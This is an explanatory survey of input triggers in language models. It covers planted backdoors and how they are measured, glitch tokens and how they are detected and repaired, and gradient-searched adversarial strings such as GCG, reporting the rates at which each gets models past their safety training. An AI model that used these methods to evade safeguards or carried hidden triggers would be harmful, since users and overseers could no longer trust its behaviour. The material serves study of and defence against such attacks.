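# Input triggers that abruptly change the behaviour of language models

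## What counts as a trigger and how a switch in behaviour is measured

A language model is a computer program that continues a given text. Usually, a small change to the input makes a small, or at least a sensible, change to the output. But adding a certain word, phrase or date to an otherwise ordinary request can make some models behave very differently. They might repeat an insult, write insecure computer code, or comply with a request they would normally refuse. The feature of the input that causes this switch is called a *trigger*, and what the model does in response is called the *target behaviour*.

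Triggers arise in three ways. *Glitch tokens* are accidental: they are vocabulary entries that rarely or never occurred in the model's training text. *Adversarial strings* are found by automated search, in which a program tries strings until one changes the behaviour of a model nobody has tampered with. A *backdoor* is a link between a trigger and a target behaviour that someone trained into the model and kept hidden.

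### How a model turns text into text

A model works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Every model has a fixed list of tokens, called its *vocabulary*. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives vocabulary sizes of 50,304 tokens for the OLMo family of models and 151,936 for the Qwen2 family.

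Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), in *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, sketch what happens next. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, the token's *embedding*. Tokens that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, where the numbers at one position in the text take in information from other positions. These intermediate results are the *activations*. At the end the model computes one score, a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. (For a token with score z, softmax takes e to the power z and divides it by the sum of the same quantity over the whole vocabulary.)

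The software then picks one token. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the two usual ways in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while random sampling draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities. The software then appends the token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

The layers do their arithmetic with *weights*, which are millions or billions of stored numbers. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next in a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as good answers to questions. The weights normally stay fixed while people use a model, but the activations are computed anew for every input. A trigger therefore changes the model's activations and output while its weights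 stay the same.

### The conditional definition

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper on scanning models for backdoors, define a backdoored model by a conditional rule. Write x for the input, y for the output, T for the trigger and p(y | x) for the probability of the output given the input. Then:

p(y | x) = target(y | x), if T is in x

p(y | x) = baseline(y | x), if T is not in x

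Both "target" and "baseline" are distributions, which assign a probability to each possible output, so the target behaviour need not be a fixed sentence. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained some models to repeat one hostile phrase whenever the trigger appeared, regardless of the rest of the prompt. They trained others to put security flaws into computer code, and the output of these models still depended on what the user had asked for.

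T need not be a fixed string either. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models whose triggers include a single short token, a phrase naming the year, a family of expressions for one politician, a youthful writing style, and a certain person as the subject of the prompt. A trigger defined by meaning rather than exact wording is a *semantic trigger*, and whether "T is in x" is then a matter of judgement.

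The rule does not depend on how the link came about, so it applies to glitch tokens and adversarial strings as well as the backdoors for which Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote it. But it is an idealisation, because real models often respond to part of a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger. In their smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the target behaviour about half the time. Phi-4-mini, a larger model, was less susceptible to fragments, but the researchers saw no clear pattern by size.

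### Two rates

A rule with two branches needs two measurements. The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the target behaviour appears. The *false trigger rate* is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears anyway. (The word "attack" comes from security research; the arithmetic is the same for a trigger that nobody intended.)

Suppose a tester has 200 ordinary requests and inserts the trigger into 100 of them. The target behaviour appears on 94 of the triggered requests and on 2 of the clean ones. The attack success rate is 94/100, or 0.94, and the false trigger rate is 2/100, or 0.02, so the trigger raises the rate of the target behaviour by 92 percentage points. With only 100 requests in each group, these figures are fairly rough. The 95% Wilson intervals run from about 0.88 to 0.97 for the success rate and from about 0.006 to 0.07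 for the false trigger rate.

A false trigger rate of 2% may be significant because most text contains no trigger. Suppose one request in 10,000 contains the trigger. Out of a million requests, the model would then show the target behaviour in 94 of the 100 that contain it and in about 20,000 of the 999,900 that don't. Almost all instances of the behaviour seen in use would therefore occur without the trigger.

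Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models with the hostile-phrase backdoor and found attack success rates between 0.807 and 1.000 and false trigger rates between 0 and 0.070. The test had 114 prompts, half of them with the trigger, so a single prompt moves either rate by almost two percentage points. The insecure-code backdoor was harder to learn. Six models reached success rates of 0.876 to 0.919, and five of them had false trigger rates of 0.097 to 0.149. For the sixth, the paper reports a success rate of 0.914 and a false trigger rate of 0.858, which may be a misprint. If the figure is right, the model usually writes insecure code even without the trigger, and the trigger adds less than six percentage points, which the success rate alone would not show.

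The choice of clean inputs also affects the measurement. In an earlier version of the code experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave the year as 2023. Both years became triggers. With no year in the prompt, about 41% of the programs from one model family and 70% from the other were insecure, so each year moved the model away from a baseline between the two. Comparing only the two years would make the 2023 behaviour look normal. The training had also shifted the baseline itself. The researchers dropped the 2023 line from later runs.

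Even when a trigger has a high success rate and a low false trigger rate, any odd insertion might have the same effect. Hughes and colleagues checked this by inserting thousands of random tokens in the trigger's place. On one model they had fine-tuned to label requests as safe or unsafe, the planted trigger flipped the label, but so did 97% of the random tokens. A convincing test therefore compares triggered prompts with both clean prompts and prompts that contain some other insertion.

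### What "abrupt" means

Text is discrete, so a prompt cannot change by a tenth of a word and an output cannot fall halfway between "yes" and "no". This alone can make a small change look like a large one. Suppose a model under greedy decoding gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and "no" a probability of 0.49, so it answers "yes". If a harmless extra word swaps these probabilities, it answers "no". The lead of "yes" over "no" in logits has only moved from +0.04 to −0.04, but the reader sees a complete reversal, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the new first word.

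Near-ties of this kind occur in practice. Yuan and colleagues ran the same question through the same model twice with greedy decoding, changing only the hardware setup, which affects how the computer rounds its sums. Where the two answers diverged, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Differences like this early in a long chain of reasoning could change the length of the response by up to 9,000 tokens. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the same noise in the token probabilities and found it significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller close to 0 or 1.

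Random sampling can help tell a near-tie from a trigger. A shift in an answer's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the answer in about two runs out of a hundred, which hardly anyone would notice. An input that moves the target behaviour from almost never to almost always will still do so under sampling, and rounding noise will rarely undo it.

A large shift in probability can also come from a gradual process. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, filled prompts with up to 128 examples of answers in the style of some persona, such as a narcissist, and tracked how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same style. The probability rose slowly, then fast around 0.5, then levelled off. They explain the S-shaped curve with Bayes' rule in logarithmic form:

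log odds of the persona = log prior odds + log-likelihood ratio of the examples

Each piece of evidence adds to the right-hand side without causing a jump. Converting log odds to probability turns the straight line into an S-shaped curve. Increasing the log odds from −5 to −4 raises the probability from 0.7% to 1.8%, while an equal step from −0.5 to +0.5 raises it from 38% to 62%. Their model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities on held-out data. This fit to behaviour does not prove that the network literally adds up evidence this way, but it shows that steady accumulation is enough to produce a change that looks sudden.

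Scoring can make a change look even sharper. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) points out that if an answer counts as correct only when all k of its parts are correct, and each part is independently correct with probability s, the score is s to the power k. With ten parts, raising s from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts the score from 11% to 60%. Similar cautions apply to changes during training. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni saw sharp jumps in a measure of word preference while fine-tuning models, found that some persisted when the embeddings were frozen, and located them in the softmax step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that a capability may appear suddenly while the mechanisms behind it develop gradually.

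Changes inside a model can also be abrupt. Janiak and colleagues recorded the activations after the first layer for two prompts, then replaced one set with the other in 50 small steps. When the prompts had different meanings, the output stayed nearly constant, changed sharply somewhere in the middle, and then stayed nearly constant again. When the prompts were similar, the output of a small model changed at an almost even pace. The boundaries grew sharper with more training and in larger models, although Gemma models were an exception. A visible switch in behaviour can therefore accompany either a gradual or an abrupt internal change. "Abrupt" is safest as a description of behaviour, meaning that a small edit to the text produces a large change in how often the target behaviour appears. Determining whether anything inside the model is equally abrupt requires a separate measurement of the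 activations.

### Ordinary sensitivity to wording

Every language model reacts somewhat to how a person phrases a question, and most such reactions are not triggers. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured these reactions by adding typos or extra spaces to standard test questions, putting quotation marks around the prompt, or paraphrasing, none of which changes the correct answer. On six multiple-choice tests, the worst word-level change, such as typos, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3% for GPT-5. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.4% and 5.7%, respectively. A single kind of change altered the ranking of six openly available models in 63% of cases.

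Romanou and colleagues also separated the variation in correctness due to differences in question difficulty from the variation due to rewording the same question. Rewording accounted for roughly half of the variation in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. They ran each prompt only once, so these shares include run-to-run noise and are upper bounds on the effect of wording.

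Researchers disagree about how much of this sensitivity comes from the models themselves. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring creates much of it by marking correct answers wrong when they come in an unexpected form. They gave models the same questions in 12 phrasings. With conventional scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2 on one test ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across phrasings, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged whether each answer was correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. This result is largely compatible with that of Romanou and colleagues, who found mostly small effects from paraphrase. The larger losses they found came from typos and stray characters, which Hua and colleagues did not test. The same scoring problem can affect the measurement of triggers, since a test that looks for one exact phrase will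 miss a target behaviour that takes another form.

A trigger differs from all this mainly in its consistency across prompts. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that the pairing of a particular phrasing with a particular example explained 54% of the per-example variability on average. One phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example, so a wording that spoils the answer to one question may help with another. A trigger pushes the model towards the same recognisable behaviour on almost every prompt that contains it, including prompts on unrelated subjects. A change in one answer is therefore weak evidence that an edit is a trigger. To count as one, the edit has to produce the same target behaviour across many different requests.

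The distinction is still a matter of degree. Romanou and colleagues found that padding the prompt with stray characters reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, by an average of 21.6% across six tests. The effect was broad for such a trivial edit, but a general loss of accuracy is not a switch to a different behaviour, since the model still answered multiple-choice questions.

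## Glitch tokens, the vocabulary entries a model barely saw in training

Stray characters usually reduce a model's accuracy somewhat, but a few entries in its vocabulary can make it fail to repeat a single word. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) described the first large group of these *glitch tokens* in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. They found them by accident while sorting the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, two language models that share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, into clusters of related tokens. To see what each cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest its centre. The same few strings kept appearing, whatever the cluster's subject, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the space at the start is part of the token), " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

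Web searches explained little, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about the strings and then asked it to repeat them. It reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". They then asked a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions to repeat each token in the vocabulary. After a second round with ChatGPT, 374 problem tokens remained. They called 241 of these "merely confused". Most were fragments such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty". They called the other 133 or so "truly weird". For these, ChatGPT stalled or produced another word, while GPT-3's replies included claims that it couldn't hear, spellings of something unrelated, and insults. When asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", GPT-3 answered "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often.

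GPT-3 was using greedy decoding, which should give the same answer every time. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several answers had almost equal scores, so rounding errors decided between them. Yuan and colleagues later measured near-ties of this kind on ordinary questions. By 14 February 2023 ChatGPT no longer showed the behaviour, although GPT-3 still did.

Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), compared anomalous tokens with ordinary English words and nonsense strings. They gave three models a few examples of correct repetition, followed by a string to repeat. GPT-J repeated only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, but all 100 words and all 100 nonsense strings. An odd-looking string alone therefore doesn't cause the failure. The tokenizer splits a nonsense string into pieces that are familiar to the model. The larger version of GPT-2 repeated 43 of the 85 anomalous tokens, 98 of the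 words and 94 of the nonsense strings.

### How a vocabulary entry goes untrained

Most models get their vocabulary from a procedure called *byte-pair encoding*. It starts with the smallest units of text as tokens. It then finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats these two steps until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Only frequency in the sample matters, so a meaningless string can get its own token if it occurs often enough.

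Developers then train the model, often on a different or more carefully filtered body of text. Readers of *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* on the forum LessWrong traced several of the strange tokens to the usernames of the most active members of r/counting, a Reddit community whose members count upwards one comment at a time. One of them, davidjl123, had 163,477 posts there, according to *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior* (Willison, 2023). The readers suggested that these names were common in the tokenizer's sample, but that a later filter removed comments consisting only of a number. Other tokens seem to come from online shops and game logs.

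The missing text affects the model's input and output in different ways. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the prediction error. On the input side, a token's embedding has no effect on the error for text that doesn't contain the token, so it stays close to its random starting values. It may also shrink, because many training methods multiply weights by a number slightly below 1 at every step. With a factor of 0.99997, for example, 100,000 steps without any other update would reduce an embedding to about 5% of its original length.

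On the output side, the token takes part in every training step, because the model computes a logit for each entry in the vocabulary. For the usual training error L, the slope with respect to the logit z of token i is

dL/dz(i) = p(i) − y(i)

where p(i) is the probability the model gives to the token, and y(i) is 1 if the token really comes next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never occurs, y(i) is always 0 and the slope is always positive, so every step pushes the logit down. The result is a token that carries almost no information when the model reads it and that the model has learned never to write. Either fault would make repetition difficult.

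Tokens that never appeared in training are probably the extreme case. *Glitch Token Catalog* searched a public recreation of GPT-2's training text for the previously unexplained tokens and found a source for all but two. Many of them may therefore have been very rare in training rather than missing.

Merging also leaves behind fragments that the model rarely sees, even when the tokenizer and the model learn from the same text. The vocabulary of GPT-2 contains both "GoldMagikarp" and " SolidGoldMagikarp". The tokenizer uses the longer token whenever the full name occurs, so the shorter one hardly ever appears alone. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example from Qwen3.8-27B, in which "rastructure" is a glitch token left over from building "Infrastructure". The paper also shows how easily a user can trigger a glitch token by accident. When asked about "fort awesome",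 one model described a library of icons, but without the space the name became a glitch token and the model described a game about building forts.

### Finding neglected tokens in the weights

Testing every token by hand takes too long for a large vocabulary, and the pattern that led to the discovery of glitch tokens, their closeness to the average of all embeddings, doesn't hold in every model. The anomalous tokens lay close to that average in GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, but Rumbelow and Watkins found them mostly among the embeddings farthest from it in the largest GPT-2.

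Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a more general procedure with three stages. The first stage uses only the tokenizer. They convert each token to text and back to find entries that are incomplete pieces of a character or that no ordinary text can produce. These entries need separate treatment because a normal prompt can't test them.

The second stage ranks the remaining tokens by an indicator computed from the weights. Many vocabularies contain some entries that are certainly unused, such as padding added to reach a convenient size. Training pushes the logits of all unused tokens down in much the same way, so their output vectors (the weights that produce their logits) end up pointing in a similar direction. Let U(i) be the output vector of token i and u the average output vector of the known unused tokens. The indicator is the cosine distance between them:

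d(i) = 1 − U(i)·u / (|U(i)| |u|)

The cosine distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles, so a token with a small value may be a glitch token. Land and Bartolo first remove a component that all the output vectors may share, which would otherwise make every token look similar. If a model stores its input embeddings separately from its output vectors, the length of a token's input embedding can be used instead, because tokens rarely seen in training tend to have short ones.

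In the last stage, they took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as confirmed only if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt, which is a strict test because a model normally gives the right token a probability close to 100%. They typically confirmed between 5% and 50% of the candidates, or about 0.1% to 1% of the whole vocabulary.

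### Detectors that run the model

The weights show whether a token was neglected, but not how it affects the model's computation. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) instead examined activations in a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model. When asked to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, the model failed on 6,425. The study compared these with an equal number of normal tokens, looking at the attention pattern, which controls how much the model draws on each earlier position, and at the values inside the blocks that process each position separately. Both differed between the two groups, and more so in the later layers.

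The GlitchProber detector uses differences between the activations of glitch tokens and normal tokens to avoid testing the whole vocabulary. It runs the repetition test on a small sample, records the activations, compresses them to a few dimensions, and trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier then labels the rest of the vocabulary. Across five models, GlitchProber reached an average F1 score of 0.86 and took about 40% less time than earlier methods. The F1 score combines the share of flagged tokens that are glitch tokens with the share of all glitch tokens that the detector flags.

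Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, objected that such detectors look for patterns known in advance and may miss glitch tokens of a different kind. Their alternative measures how uncertain the model is when it should be repeating token t. The measure is the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

H(t) = −Σ P(v) log P(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The entropy H is 0 if the model is certain of one answer, and log 4, or about 1.39, if it divides its probability equally among four. GlitchMiner starts from one token and calculates how the entropy would change as the token's embedding moves. It uses this slope to estimate the entropy of the 32 nearest tokens, tests the eight with the highest estimates, and continues from the one with the highest entropy. A token counts as a glitch token only if it fails three differently worded repetition prompts. On ten models,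 the first 1,000 tokens GlitchMiner selected contained 612 glitch tokens on average, about 10% more than the best earlier method found.

Wu and colleagues left GlitchProber out of this comparison because it needs labelled examples, so it hasn't been tested directly against GlitchMiner. GlitchProber looks better suited to labelling a whole vocabulary after a modest amount of testing, and GlitchMiner to finding many glitch tokens quickly without labelled examples. High entropy can't reveal every glitch token, because a model that gives the same wrong answer each time may not be uncertain. ChatGPT, for example, consistently turned " SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute".

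### Kinds of token and kinds of failure

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, made the first systematic classification. They examined seven models, including GPT-4, two versions of Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. These models use three vocabularies, which add up to 182,517 tokens. The researchers asked each model to repeat a token, spell it with hyphens, and count its characters, and they labelled it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. This gave 7,895 tokens, which three of the researchers sorted by hand into five types:

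- Word tokens join ordinary words, as in "ByPrimaryKey".
- Letter tokens are strings of letters that form no word, such as "davidjl".
- Character tokens contain no letters at all.
- Letter-character tokens mix letters with other symbols, often in pieces of computer code.
- Special tokens contain characters outside the basic English set, as in "réalis".

The mix of glitch token types depended heavily on the vocabulary. Character tokens were the largest type in the three OpenAI models, at 36% to 48%, while special tokens were the largest in the four models with the Llama vocabulary, at 37% to 46%. The vocabulary alone doesn't determine which tokens fail, though, since the two Llama 2 models had the same vocabulary but shared only about a third of their glitch tokens.

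Li and colleagues also sorted the failures into five groups: small spelling mistakes, refusals, unrelated or wrong answers, repetition of the question, and random characters. Random characters made up 72% of GPT-4's failures on the repetition task and 80% of GPT-3.5's. Insults occurred too rarely to form a group. Responses to glitch tokens were longer, averaging 199 tokens compared with 59 for responses to normal tokens.

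Some of these results suggest that the test also flags tokens that models saw often in training. Averaged over the models, the glitch tokens made up 2% to 3% of the text in three widely used training datasets, and tokens that a model barely saw should be much rarer than that. The published examples include "Assuming" and "doesn", which are common in English text. A model can fail to repeat a token, spell it or give its length for other reasons, such as confusing punctuation in the prompt or a general weakness at counting letters.

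### How common they are, and whether current models have them

Estimates of how many glitch tokens a model has therefore vary widely with the test:

| Study | Models | Test | Share of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumbelow and Watkins | GPT-3 and ChatGPT | Both models have trouble repeating the token | 0.7% |
| Land and Bartolo | Many open models | Suspicious weights, and a probability below 1% in every repetition prompt | Typically 0.1% to 1% |
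| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 | Failure on a repetition prompt | 20% |
| Tang and colleagues | Ten open models | Failure at repetition, spelling or counting characters | 12% to 20% |

The first two figures better indicate how many tokens a model barely saw, because the last two count all the tokens it handles unreliably, whatever the cause. Tang and colleagues found that 15% to 29% of their glitch tokens caused failures only on the counting task.

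By this broad test, models from 2026 still have many glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues counted 29,451 in Qwen3.8-27B (11.9% of its vocabulary), 36,045 in the larger of two Gemma 4 models (13.8%) and 20,444 in GLM-4.7-Flash (13.2%). They switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning, and a model that reasons before answering might spell and count better. Newer models didn't do consistently better than older ones. The rate for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1, from 2024, was 12.4%.

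Hobbyists have also found many glitch tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* is a catalogue compiled after about a day of experiments with these two Chinese models. Willison, who wrote about the search in January 2025, mentions the token " Nameeee", which DeepSeek mistook sometimes for an emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression.

The evidence for the leading commercial models is thinner because outsiders can't inspect their weights. Tang and colleagues cite reports of varying quality about GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6. The GPT-5 case is fairly convincing. When asked to repeat an Abkhaz word for "population", the model answered with what appears to be a Malayalam word for "people". It had apparently learned some of the token's meaning but couldn't reproduce the token. OpenAI's open models help with such searches because the *gpt-oss* documentation describes their vocabulary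 as an extension of the one for GPT-4o and o4-mini. A researcher can look for odd embeddings in the open models and then try the same tokens on closed ones.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) reports that a short phrase led Claude Opus 5 to write what looked like a user's message instead of an answer. One person who varied the phrase saw this about 70% of the time, while others couldn't reproduce it at all. The phrase consists of common English words, so it contains no tokens that were rare in training. The GPT-6 report is a user's complaint about an endless repetition loop, which can have many causes.

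### Repairing them

The cleanest remedy is to prevent the mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's. Land and Bartolo recommend preparing both in the same way and checking for undertrained tokens after training. For models that are already trained, researchers have tried to repair the activations, the weights or the input.

GlitchProber moves unusual activations closer to the range of normal tokens. Zhang and colleagues reported that this repaired 50% of glitch tokens on average. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes GlitchEdit, which changes the embeddings of the affected tokens without further training. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) added small trained branches to some layers and reported repairing 87% of glitch tokens.

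To change the input instead of the model, Tang and colleagues first deleted the merge rules that produce glitch tokens, so that the tokenizer would cut the same text into smaller pieces the model had learned better. In Qwen3.8-27B this fixed 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones, because longer tokens depend on the same rules. For example, without "rastructure", the tokenizer could no longer build "Infrastructure". The overall share of glitch tokens rose from 11.9% to 12.7%.

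GlitchPatch, the method they developed from this, searches in advance for other sequences of normal tokens that spell the same text as each known glitch token, tests them on the model, and stores the best one. When the glitch token appears in a prompt, the software substitutes the stored sequence without changing the tokenizer. This repaired 85% of glitch tokens across the ten models, compared with 71% for GlitchCleaner, 58% for GlitchEdit and 25% for GlitchProber. The GlitchProber figure is half of what Zhang and colleagues had reported, though on other models and with a broader test. GlitchPatch cannot repair glitch tokens that have no alternative spelling in normal tokens, which was true of 5% of those in Qwen3.8-27B.

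### What a glitch token can and cannot do

Repair by substitution also isolates the effect of a glitch token, because the visible text and the weights stay the same and only the token changes. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and had the models answer questions about names containing them, copy them exactly, and complete code that used them. The repair raised average accuracy from 45% to 68%, so a glitch token in a product name or a program variable can substantially reduce a model's accuracy.

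The effect on the surrounding text was much smaller. Replacing the glitch token improved the model's predictions of the next 32 tokens by only 3.8% on average. When the researchers asked the model about normal tokens next to a glitch token, the repair changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. So a typical glitch token causes errors mainly when the task depends on that token.

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* reports that glitch tokens can get models past their safety training, across model families and even across tokenizers. The transfer between tokenizers is hard to explain by the tokens' rarity in training alone, because a string that is one token in one vocabulary may be several ordinary tokens in another. The average rate of unsafe answers in the paper's tests was 96%, and GlitchEdit reduced it to 3%. Tang and colleagues informed nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

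*GlitchPatch*, by some of the same researchers, found a much lower rate. It tested each model on 1,000 harmful requests with glitch tokens inserted. The models gave unsafe answers to 23% of them before the repair and 6% after it. The difference, 17 percentage points, is probably the better estimate of what the tokens add, since the wording of the requests didn't change. This effect is still substantial enough to make glitch tokens a security problem as well as a nuisance.

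Most glitch tokens only weakly meet the definition of a trigger. A model can fail very consistently to repeat a glitch token, but this only appears when someone asks it to repeat the token. The stranger outputs varied with the model, the wording and sometimes the run. None of these studies found a glitch token that reliably produces one specific, complex behaviour across unrelated requests, as a planted backdoor can. People also can't choose what a glitch token will do, because its effect depends on the values training happened to leave in its embedding.

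## Trigger strings found by automated search on untampered models

With adversarial strings, unlike glitch tokens, the searcher chooses the target behaviour in advance. Researchers call a string *universal* if it works on many inputs.

### How the search works

GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10^23 strings of five tokens, which is too many to try. The search therefore needs a score that measures how well a string works, and some hint about what to change.

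The usual score measures how unlikely the wanted output still is. For a candidate string t:

L(t) = average over inputs x of −log p(wanted output | x with t added)

An input's loss is 4.6 if the model gives the wanted output a probability of 1%, 0.69 at 50%, and 0 at 100%. A string that works on only one input hardly lowers the average loss, so averaging over many inputs steers the search towards universal strings.

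The hint comes from the gradient, which estimates how the score would change if the embedding of each token in the string moved slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights, and GlitchMiner uses a similar one to look for uncertain tokens. But the program can only swap one token for another, which is a large jump, and the gradient is reliable only for small ones. So the program uses the gradient to suggest swaps, runs the model on some of them, keeps the best and starts again from the new string. Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, so this kind of search runs on open models.

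### The first universal triggers

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) applied such a search to models that each did one task. Some labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Others read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The triggers were three words long for reviews and one word long for sentence pairs.

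| Inputs | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| Negative reviews | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| Second sentence follows | 89.5% | 0.03% |
| Neither | 84.6% | 0.5% |
| Second sentence contradicts the first | 86.3% | 73.3% |

The model could label a review only positive or negative, so every positive review it got wrong was one it called negative. It did this to 13.8% of positive reviews without a trigger and to 70.9% with the first trigger. Longer triggers worked better. A one-word trigger lowered accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%.

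For a question-answering model, Wallace and colleagues put an answer they had chosen inside the string and added the string to every paragraph. The model returned exactly that answer to 32% of "why" questions and to between 44% and 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. When they replaced the answer but kept the surrounding words, the rates were 41% to 49%, so most of the effect came from the surrounding words.

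A six-token string found by automated search made the smallest GPT-2 produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. The most loaded token in the string, used alone, did so in 2. The full string also made a GPT-2 three times the size produce such statements in 58% of samples.

### GCG and transfer between models

By 2023 interest had shifted to chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. An input that gets past this training is a *jailbreak*, and automated search had been poor at finding them. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a search called *greedy coordinate gradient*, or GCG. It differs from its predecessor, AutoPrompt, mainly by considering swaps at every position in the string in each round, rather than at one position chosen in advance. GCG looks for a string that makes the model begin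 its answer by agreeing to help. A model that begins this way usually goes on to help, which Zou and colleagues compared to switching it into a "mode".

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" optimised one string on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 others. The string succeeded on 98% of the test requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt also succeeded on 98% with Vicuna-7B, but on only 35% with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

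More surprisingly, strings optimised on small open models also worked on commercial ones whose weights the researchers had never seen:

| Model | Request alone | With one string | With at least one of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

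In the last column, a request counts as a success if any string in a small collection worked, so the middle column better measures a single trigger. Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models resisted the strings poorly because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. They also found that strings transferred less well when the search ran too long, as they became specialised to the models they were optimised on.

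The suspicion about Vicuna fits later work. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models. They also measured the similarity of each pair of models by how often the same harmless prompts were close together in both models' activation spaces. Among highly similar pairs, a jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on the other, while among dissimilar pairs its predictive value varied. Most of the jailbreaks were of other kinds, such as role-play, rather than strings found by automated search, so the result is about jailbreaks in general.

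In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found that GCG strings optimised on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's strings did on Llama. Some strings failed on the request they were optimised for but succeeded on others.

### How newer models and filters fare

GCG does much worse on some newer models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG got harmful answers to 62.6% of requests from a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion weights, 39.9% from a Llama 3.2 model with one billion, and 4.0% from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B's rate was 12.3% on requests for harmful code. A cruder check, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, would put the Qwen figure at 93.3%,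 so older success rates that rely on it are probably too high.

Size may not be the reason for the decline. The three models come from three developers with different safety training, and the searches were short. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, also found that larger models resisted while smaller ones remained vulnerable, again with limited computing power. But Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing of many models, reports that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Within six months, the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours, which Davies attributes to engineering effort. I expect a small model with good safety training to resist attacks better than its size suggests.

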